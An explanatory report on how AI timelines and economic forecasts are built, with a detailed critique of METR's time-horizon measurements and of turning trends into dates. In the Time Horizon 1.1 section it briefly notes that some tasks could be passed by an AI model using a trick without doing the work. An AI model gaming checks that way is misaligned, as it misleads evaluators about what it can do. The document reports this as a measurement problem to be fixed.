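# How AI Timelines and Forecasts of AI's Economic Effects Are Made, and How Strong Their Evidence Is

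## What these forecasts claim and what counts as evidence for them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as writing software without human help or matching professionals at every kind of desk work. AI researchers, companies, research institutes and hobbyists publish timelines. Economists make related forecasts of how AI will affect jobs, wages and output. Governments planning for retraining or national security look at both, as do investors deciding how much to spend on data centres.

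Many of the forecast dates have moved closer in recent years. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' probabilities for future events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the site's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with human-level ability across most mental work, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Economic forecasts are more modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US economic growth of 2.5% a year, half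 a percentage point above the usual medium-run projection. Whether these two expectations conflict depends on exactly what each one predicts.

### Ability, adoption and economic effect

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once at least one AI system can do a task, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include that capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets or national security are large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast economic change, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

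Nobody knows how long the gaps between the stages will last for AI. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues give both figures and warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the electrification figure concerns productivity, while signing up for a chatbot is only the shallowest kind of adoption. Still, software spreads without new wiring, and a capable enough AI system might help install itself.

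Lee (2026) points out in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* that everyday use of a capable system also depends on cost, the data a firm holds, legal constraints, what managers believe and what workers will accept. Adoption therefore needs its own forecasts. Some come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of 339 experts who answer questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert predicted AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. That forecast doesn't show whether AI could assist with more hours, or how its assistance would affect pay.

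Radiology is the occupation where people have argued longest about whether AI will replace workers. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do the job better in five to ten years, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Ten years have now passed, and Hinton was partly right about AI's ability. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved hundreds of AI models for medical imaging, according to Reed Smith's *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists’ services*, a law firm's summary of a magazine article. But each approval covers one product for a stated use, which is narrower than a radiologist's job.

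Approvals also don't record what happens in hospitals. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares the current tools to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. One doctor's comparison is also weak evidence. To settle the question, someone would have to record how often radiologists use the tools and how long reading a scan takes with and without them.

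*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and that demand was growing fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in the field will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to CNN, which gives an ageing population and heavier use of imaging as likely reasons. Suppose that the number of scans rises by 30% while AI lets each radiologist read 20% more of them. Hospitals then need about 8% more radiologists (1.3 ÷ 1.2), even though the tools work. Nobody could therefore have predicted the job figures from the tools' test results alone. AI may still have reduced demand for radiologists, since hospitals might have wanted even more of them without the tools.

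### Why one date is not a forecast

A complete timeline is a probability distribution that gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each date. Three dates summarize it. The forecaster sees a 10% chance that the milestone will arrive by the 10th percentile, a 50% chance by the 50th (the median), and a 90% chance by the 90th, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later or never.

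*Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (Forethought, March 2026), examines Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the best-known forecasters who expect early dates. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, his 10th percentile was 2027, and his 90th was after 2050. By American presidential term, the distribution gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later terms. An official who hears only "2030" will probably plan for the next term and neglect the other periods, which together have a 65% chance. Ord adds that most listeners treat a named year as the point at which they can complain if nothing has happened.

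The mode and the median can be years apart in a skewed distribution like this one, and reporters have confused them. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland, who forecasts with Kokotajlo at the research group AI Futures Project, objected that newspapers had compared the group's old mode with its new median. A comparison of medians would have shown Kokotajlo's forecast moving from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

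A group's median forecast may be a date that few of its members would give as their own median. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. With *n* respondents, the group's probability of arrival by date *t* is F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n, where Fᵢ(t) is the probability from respondent *i*'s curve. The published median is the date at which F(t) reaches one half.

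### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else happens, and the assumption easily drops out in retelling. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, would arrive before 2100. Supposing that it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It would be wrong to shorten this to "experts see even odds of AGI by 2050". Multiplying through gives 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%, by that year. Even odds overall require the conditional curve to reach 62.5%, somewhere around 2057 if the probability builds up evenly between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

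In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecast dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Before then, some of its forecasters had assumed this, but the group's supplementary materials implied the opposite. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible would expect later dates.

Conditional forecasts can also show where people disagree. Karger and colleagues asked for overall economic forecasts and then for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected annual economic growth of around 4%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with roughly half the fall due to AI. A respondent's overall forecast should equal the average of their three conditional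 forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Two people's overall forecasts can therefore differ because they give the scenarios different probabilities or because they expect different outcomes in the same scenario. When the researchers separated these two sources, they found that experts' long-run disagreement was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better measurements of AI ability would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Some of it is presumably about adoption, since the scenarios specified what AI could do but not how widely it would be used.

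### What kind of evidence supports a forecast

Payroll records, logs of AI use and company revenue are direct evidence of what has happened, but they are incomplete. Lee notes that official labour statistics appear late and contain little about tasks, and that companies keep most usage data to themselves. These records are also weak evidence of why something happened. For example, a shortage of workers can push firms to buy AI, so in a field with rising wages and many AI tools, the rising wages may have led firms to adopt the tools.

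Experiments deal with that problem by giving AI to some workers at random and comparing them with the rest. They provide the best evidence of AI's causal effect for the people, task and tool studied. Lee calls such results credible local estimates that offer limited guidance on how AI will spread or affect the whole economy. The local estimates can also be wrong. The AI evaluation organisation METR found that AI sped up programmers by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks the figure is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

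Forecasting a date requires an assumption about how the present will change. Extrapolation makes the simplest one, that a measured trend will keep its shape. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. The best AI model measured could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. That length, the model's time horizon, had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster suspected that the trend had sped up, so they raised the median forecast to 24 hours and set the 20th percentile at about 15. The five hours is a measurement, the figure under 20 is an extrapolation, and the 24 is a judgement. About a month later, the forecaster thought the forecast was too low.

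A simulation model links many such assumptions with equations and calculates what they jointly imply, so its forecast is no more reliable than the assumptions. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. One of them controls whether the growth of time horizons itself speeds up, and no observation yet determines its value. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

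The remaining method is judgement, which fills the gaps in all the others. Experts know the technology, but nobody has a track record at forecasting AGI, because it has never arrived under an agreed definition. Forecasters also use judgement to decide what the measurements mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that a person can expect fast improvement on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider the benchmarks a poor measure of it. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, argues that such AI is decades away. Much of his disagreement with Lifland is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it, so another year of scores would not resolve it.

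Most published forecasts mix several of these, often in proportions that are hard to see. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update shows its mix unusually clearly. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling the speed of software engineers at the leading companies. He based this on METR's trial, which he used as a lower bound, a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about fourfold, and another researcher's private estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up for AI research work as a whole. The group extrapolated the speed-up, ran it through the model, and blended the result with two other methods using weights that each forecaster chose. For a third member, Brendan Halstead, the result was a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030, which he thought overconfident and cut to 60%. The trial is an experiment, and the staff survey is a record of opinions. Everything else is assumption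 and judgement, which may be good, but the model's decimal places don't make it more reliable.

### How the wording of the milestone moves the date

AI forecasts use quite different milestones, and even a forecaster with perfect evidence would give different dates for them. The table lists five of these milestones, including the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

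| Milestone | What has to be true | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) |
| TED-AI | AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive task | December 2030 (Kokotajlo, January 2026) |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | A commercially available system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (median expert, spring 2026) |
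| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 (AI researchers, autumn 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 (same survey) |

Much of the spread comes from who answered and when, so the effect of the wording is easier to see by comparing forecasts that one person made in the same month. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, about a year before his TED-AI date in the table. Lifland's medians were early 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI. Going from coding to all cognitive work thus added about one year to Kokotajlo's forecast and three to Lifland's, because they had different views on how quickly AI would speed up its own development. AI Futures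 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April both had moved all these dates between one and two years earlier.

For the last two rows, Grace and colleagues put the task question and the labour question to different subsets of the same population of AI researchers. The medians were 69 years apart, at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for labour, while the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. The gap between the medians is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggest that the labour question may have changed people's expectations by making them think through particular occupations first. It may also have mattered that only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue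 without major disruption. Whatever the cause, the gap shows how unsettled the respondents' views were, and neither median deserves much weight alone.

In RAND's three-stage scheme, the Automated Coder is a capability inside one company. LEAP's AGI is closer to deployment because the system must be on sale at a tolerable price, and the forecast also requires more than half the panel to agree that it exists. Full automation of labour sounds like a transformation of society, and Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

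## Measuring AI ability by the length of the tasks it completes

Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor basis for forecasts spanning many years. Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, which then can't measure further progress, and nobody can convert a score of 60% on one set of tasks into a score on another. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different kinds of task. This lets a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2026 appear on the same chart.

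Kwa, West and colleagues developed the method for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has several steps, and almost every one involves a debatable choice.

### From a set of tasks to a number of hours

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 come from the HCAST collection and take between one minute and 30 hours. The other seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every answer.

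To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and timed the attempts. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task (the ordinary average would be two and a half). Failed attempts are left out, although people failed almost half of their attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, succeeding in 286 of 558. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those would take.

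Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands. Each attempt either passes or fails, regardless of how long the model takes.

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Across all the models in the original paper, each doubling of human time lowered the average success rate by about seven percentage points. METR describes the decline for each model with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

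p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record of passes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so that nine variants of one task count as much as three unrelated tasks.

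Take a model with a horizon of four hours, and suppose that β is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8. The odds of success are then four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, which divided by 0.6 gives 2.31. The 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 doublings below four hours, or about a fifth as long, which is 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in the real figures, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

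A 99% horizon can be calculated, and for this model it would be about 71 seconds, but the number would be worthless. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, published a list of the method's limits for METR in January 2026, in which he estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score 99%.

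A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The most common misreading, which comes first on Kwa's list, is that the model can work alone for four hours. An employer also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon, since some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

In the last step, METR makes its well-known chart by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), point out in their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the curve-fitting does not produce the exponential growth by itself. If newer models had not done better on longer tasks, the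 line would be flat.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The original paper appeared in March 2025, and a later revision added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, over the whole period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

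The researchers also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, though on harder tasks than the ones GPT-4 failed.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and recalculates the results. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval shows how much the results depend on which tasks were in the set. If the tasks were unusually easy, every model's horizon could be too high while the doubling time stayed about right. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the doubling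 time than in any single horizon.

The intervals widened as models improved. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that the true figure could just as easily be three and a half hours as six and a half. The upper end is so high because the set had few tasks long enough to make the model fail, which made the limit of its ability hard to estimate.

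In January 2026 METR released a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. According to its announcement (2026), METR also changed or dropped tasks that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or that a model could pass by a trick without doing the work. METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new figures fell inside the old intervals.

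The longer tasks were hard enough to measure new models for about a month. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. METR acknowledged in its February 2026 progress report that the new set was also nearly too easy to measure models' abilities. Because models failed so few tasks, small choices in the analysis began to affect the estimates noticeably. In March METR (2026) described a mistake it had made with regularization, which discourages extreme values in curve-fitting. Correcting it cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect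 on early ones.

METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much harder tasks and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on work that a program can check. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original paper's pace. Kwa and colleagues had already found some of this speed-up, with a doubling time of 143 days for models released in 2024.

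The headline figures are an unreliable basis for calculating the growth rate. The reported horizons were 12 hours in February and 27 hours in November, which is little more than one doubling in nine months, while a doubling time of 3.6 months implies two and a half. The February estimate may have been too high, which would be consistent with its uncertainty interval. The harder tasks may also have produced shorter horizons for models of the same ability. Horizons from different sets of tasks shouldn't be combined into one trend unless METR has measured the same models on both sets.

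The November update also included work that calls for judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Companies improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which is easiest where a program can immediately check an answer, so one would expect models to do better on checkable work. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving at hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap may not be permanent.

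### How wrong the human times could be

The harshest published criticism concerns the people who were timed on the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calculates that the original HCAST times rest on about three successful attempts per task. METR recruited the testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and many of them did several tasks each. Witkin concludes that nobody can generalise from such a group to software engineers, let alone to "humans", and that the chart cannot be fixed.

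Witkin also objects that METR paid the testers by the hour, which rewards slowness. METR offered bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, but Witkin thinks the chance of earning one was too small to change the average tester's behaviour. This isn't obvious from Witkin's own description. Suppose three people do a task that takes four hours on average, at $100 an hour, and the fastest gets a $400 bonus. Dawdling for an extra hour earns $100, while a one-in-three chance of the bonus is worth about $133, so the incentives roughly cancel out.

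A more serious problem is that task times depend on how well people know the work. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers on problems in METR's code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the engineers' times. A time horizon therefore compares a model with a competent newcomer. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for the newest tasks, but if it did, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take someone who knew the code between 1.5 and 5.5 hours.

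Other errors have the opposite effect. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task takes that person more than six hours, but METR discards the attempt. Kwa defends this by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but concedes that counting the failures would increase the estimated task lengths.

Most users of the chart care about the doubling time, and METR usually argues that errors in the human completion times barely affect it. If every task takes a third as long as METR thinks, every horizon shrinks to a third and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. An expert can hardly beat a newcomer at a three-second task, but may be many times faster at an eight-hour one. Correcting for expertise would then reduce the times for long tasks by a larger proportion than those for short tasks, which would lengthen the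 doubling time.

This is right in principle, and we can estimate roughly how much it matters. Between GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes there are almost 12 doublings. If the shortest times are correct but those at o3's end are five times too long, and the error grows steadily in between, there are 2.3 fewer doublings and the doubling time rises from 207 days to about 260. An 18-fold error, the worst in METR's comparison, would make it about 320 days. That difference matters for forecasts, but the horizon would still double in less than a year.

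The long-run trend holds despite errors in estimated task length because it covers a very large range, but recent changes in its speed are more sensitive to them. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes fewer than five doublings, and a fivefold overestimate confined to the longest tasks would account for nearly half of those doublings. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with a version of this concern. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in METR's estimates could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025. The problem remains in Time Horizon 1.1, where Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks as lacking a valid measured time.

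Witkin was also right that METR's intervals ignore uncertainty about the human times, because the bootstrap treats each task's length as known. ErnestScribbler (2026) added that uncertainty to the calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The intervals around the horizons became 14% wider, much less than the "enormous" uncertainty Witkin had predicted. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler then assumed that all the testers were unusually fast, or all unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, which moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would then be about two hours or about eleven, instead of nearly five. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

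The reanalysis supports Witkin's view of the hours and METR's view of the trend. One acknowledged limitation is that METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger testers, whose speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. Correcting for this could change the doubling time, and would probably shorten it, which is the opposite of what Witkin expects. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

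### Whether the tasks are a fair sample

Kwa and colleagues listed several ways in which their tasks are tidier than real work. Nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it, there is nobody to negotiate with or compete against, and a single mistake seldom causes failure. They scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. But performance rose at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of levelling off on the messier one. This again gives more reason to doubt the stated hours than the trend, at least within the range of messiness that METR tested. Even the messiest tasks had to have an answer that a program could score,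 so how far the results carry over to actual workplaces is a separate question.

Some models may also have been trained on the answers. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions, which are very likely in training data. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original set and found that 11 had public solutions, while another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions. Memorised answers would raise the horizons unevenly, though nobody knows by how much.

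Another criticism is that the score is easy to game. Most of the progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, but METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length, and descriptions of their subjects were public. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a 50% horizon above an hour. But it failed all of the few tasks between two and four hours, many of which were hacking contests, and these failures lowered the horizon estimated from the fitted curve to 59 minutes. A company that trained its model on similar contests could have raised the horizon considerably without making the model much better at anything else.

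Critics haven't shown that any company did this for the sake of the chart, and companies had reason to do it anyway, because coding and machine learning are what they most want their models to be good at. Kwa admits that the problem is hard to avoid, because any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. To build a test that didn't overstate the models' ability at all, METR would have to make its exercises more realistic than the companies' own. Adding more tasks reduces the influence of any one of them but doesn't reduce this problem.

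To check for peculiarities in METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, and again found exponential growth. The doubling time was about 70 days, half of what METR's own tasks gave for models from about the same period. They suspect that SWE-bench's annotators underestimated how long the easy problems take humans. In a reply to readers on Transformer, Witkin argues that such comparisons prove little, since the other benchmarks also rely on guessed times and unrealistic tasks, and companies train their models heavily on all of them. This is a fair objection to treating each benchmark as independent confirmation, but it doesn't explain why models keep passing tasks they used to fail.

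Time horizons vary greatly between kinds of task, so a claim such as "AI can now do 27-hour tasks" is incomplete without the kind of task. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision is poor. For making coffee in a real kitchen, Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon at about two minutes. In one collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although price should be a decent guide to how many hours a job takes. Kwa has no explanation for this.

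### Where the scale bends

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The new version better predicted results that they had held back from the fitting. Over most of the range, each doubling of human time added about the same difficulty, but between 2 and 30 minutes difficulty hardly rose.

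A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement. METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain. The difference may arise partly because testers spent time reading instructions, which would make human completion times a poor guide to the difficulty of short tasks. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, was near the bottom of the range where difficulty rises slowly with task length, and o3 was well past the top. Some of the rise between them therefore took relatively little improvement. Growth since then has been on the steeper part of the scale, where each doubling represents a larger improvement.

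The assumed shape of the curve affects horizons at other success rates even more than it affects the 50% horizon. This includes the 80% horizon, which can look like the cautious choice to a reader who distrusts 50% reliability. METR fits only two numbers per model, so it cannot adjust the top of the curve without also moving the bottom. As a result, Kwa notes, a model that gets better at very long tasks, where it used to succeed 20% of the time, can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, estimates that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. It also shows that four reasonable trend curves fit the 1.1 data equally well but diverge when projected forward.

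The meaning of the longest time horizons is unclear. None of METR's original tasks involved working with another person, whereas most jobs that take months do. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or that it could do the whole project alone, and METR's method provides no way to tell.

Cotra also questions how useful time horizons are for long tasks, because long tasks are often easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the one before. But they can usually divide a month-long software project, and they almost have to divide one that takes several years. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by splitting them among copies of itself, in which case measuring longer horizons would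 add little information. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Cunningham has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that 20 people could finish in two weeks would then count as two weeks long, rather than about nine months under METR's present method.

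## Turning a trend line into a date

A time horizon and a doubling time give a date once the forecaster has picked a target:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the present one. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks. Full-time work comes to about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. A working month is therefore about six times the present horizon, or 2.6 doublings. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon in about 9.5 months, in September 2027. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, it would take about 18 months, until June 2028. A working year is 74 times the present horizon, or 6.2 doublings. That would take 22 months at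 the faster rate, until autumn 2028, or 43 months at the slower rate, until summer 2030.

An error in the present horizon shifts the forecast date less than an error in the doubling time, because the formula takes the logarithm of the horizon but multiplies by the doubling time. If METR's testers were unusually slow, and the true horizon is 27 hours divided by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, reaching the target takes 1.2 more doublings, or a little over four months at the faster rate. Switching to the slower rate delays the date for a working month by nine months and the date for a working year by 21 months.

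### Which years to fit

The doubling time depends on which models METR includes in the fit. With the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196.5 days over all years and 130.8 days for models released from 2023 on. The table applies three published rates to a horizon of 27 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
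| Original paper, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models from 2023 on | 4.3 months | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |

Fitting the trend over a long window averages out chance differences between individual models, but it mixes GPT-2 with systems that companies train quite differently. Estimates from a short window are noisy. For 2024 alone, METR's original paper gave a doubling time of 143 days, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 185 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Recent rates also depend more on the choice of tasks than the all-years rate does. On METR's older task set, the doubling time from 2023 on was 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211. Switching to the newer tasks cut that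 to 131 days but changed the all-years doubling time by less than a day.

The case for the short window is that benchmark scores have risen faster since late 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That was when AI companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The earlier years are misleading if these models raised the growth rate for good, but the later years are misleading if the models gave scores a single large boost.

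### Which success rate and which target

An employer who needs 80% reliability has to wait longer. METR's 50% horizons are four to six times as long as its 80% horizons. That gap is 2 to 2.6 doublings, which adds seven to nine months at the faster rate and 14 to 18 at the slower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar and that METR expects the same at higher success rates. If so, a stricter standard delays every date by a fixed period.

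Recent models fit this less well. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026), an essay on how people chart AI progress, reports that between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719 (1.3 doublings), while the 80% horizon rose by only about 40% (half a doubling). This is only one pair of models, and the gap may come from the curve-fitting, since one critic estimated that the published 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten. An error that large would shift a forecast by 3.3 doublings, or a year at the faster rate, so dates for the 80% horizon aren't very reliable.

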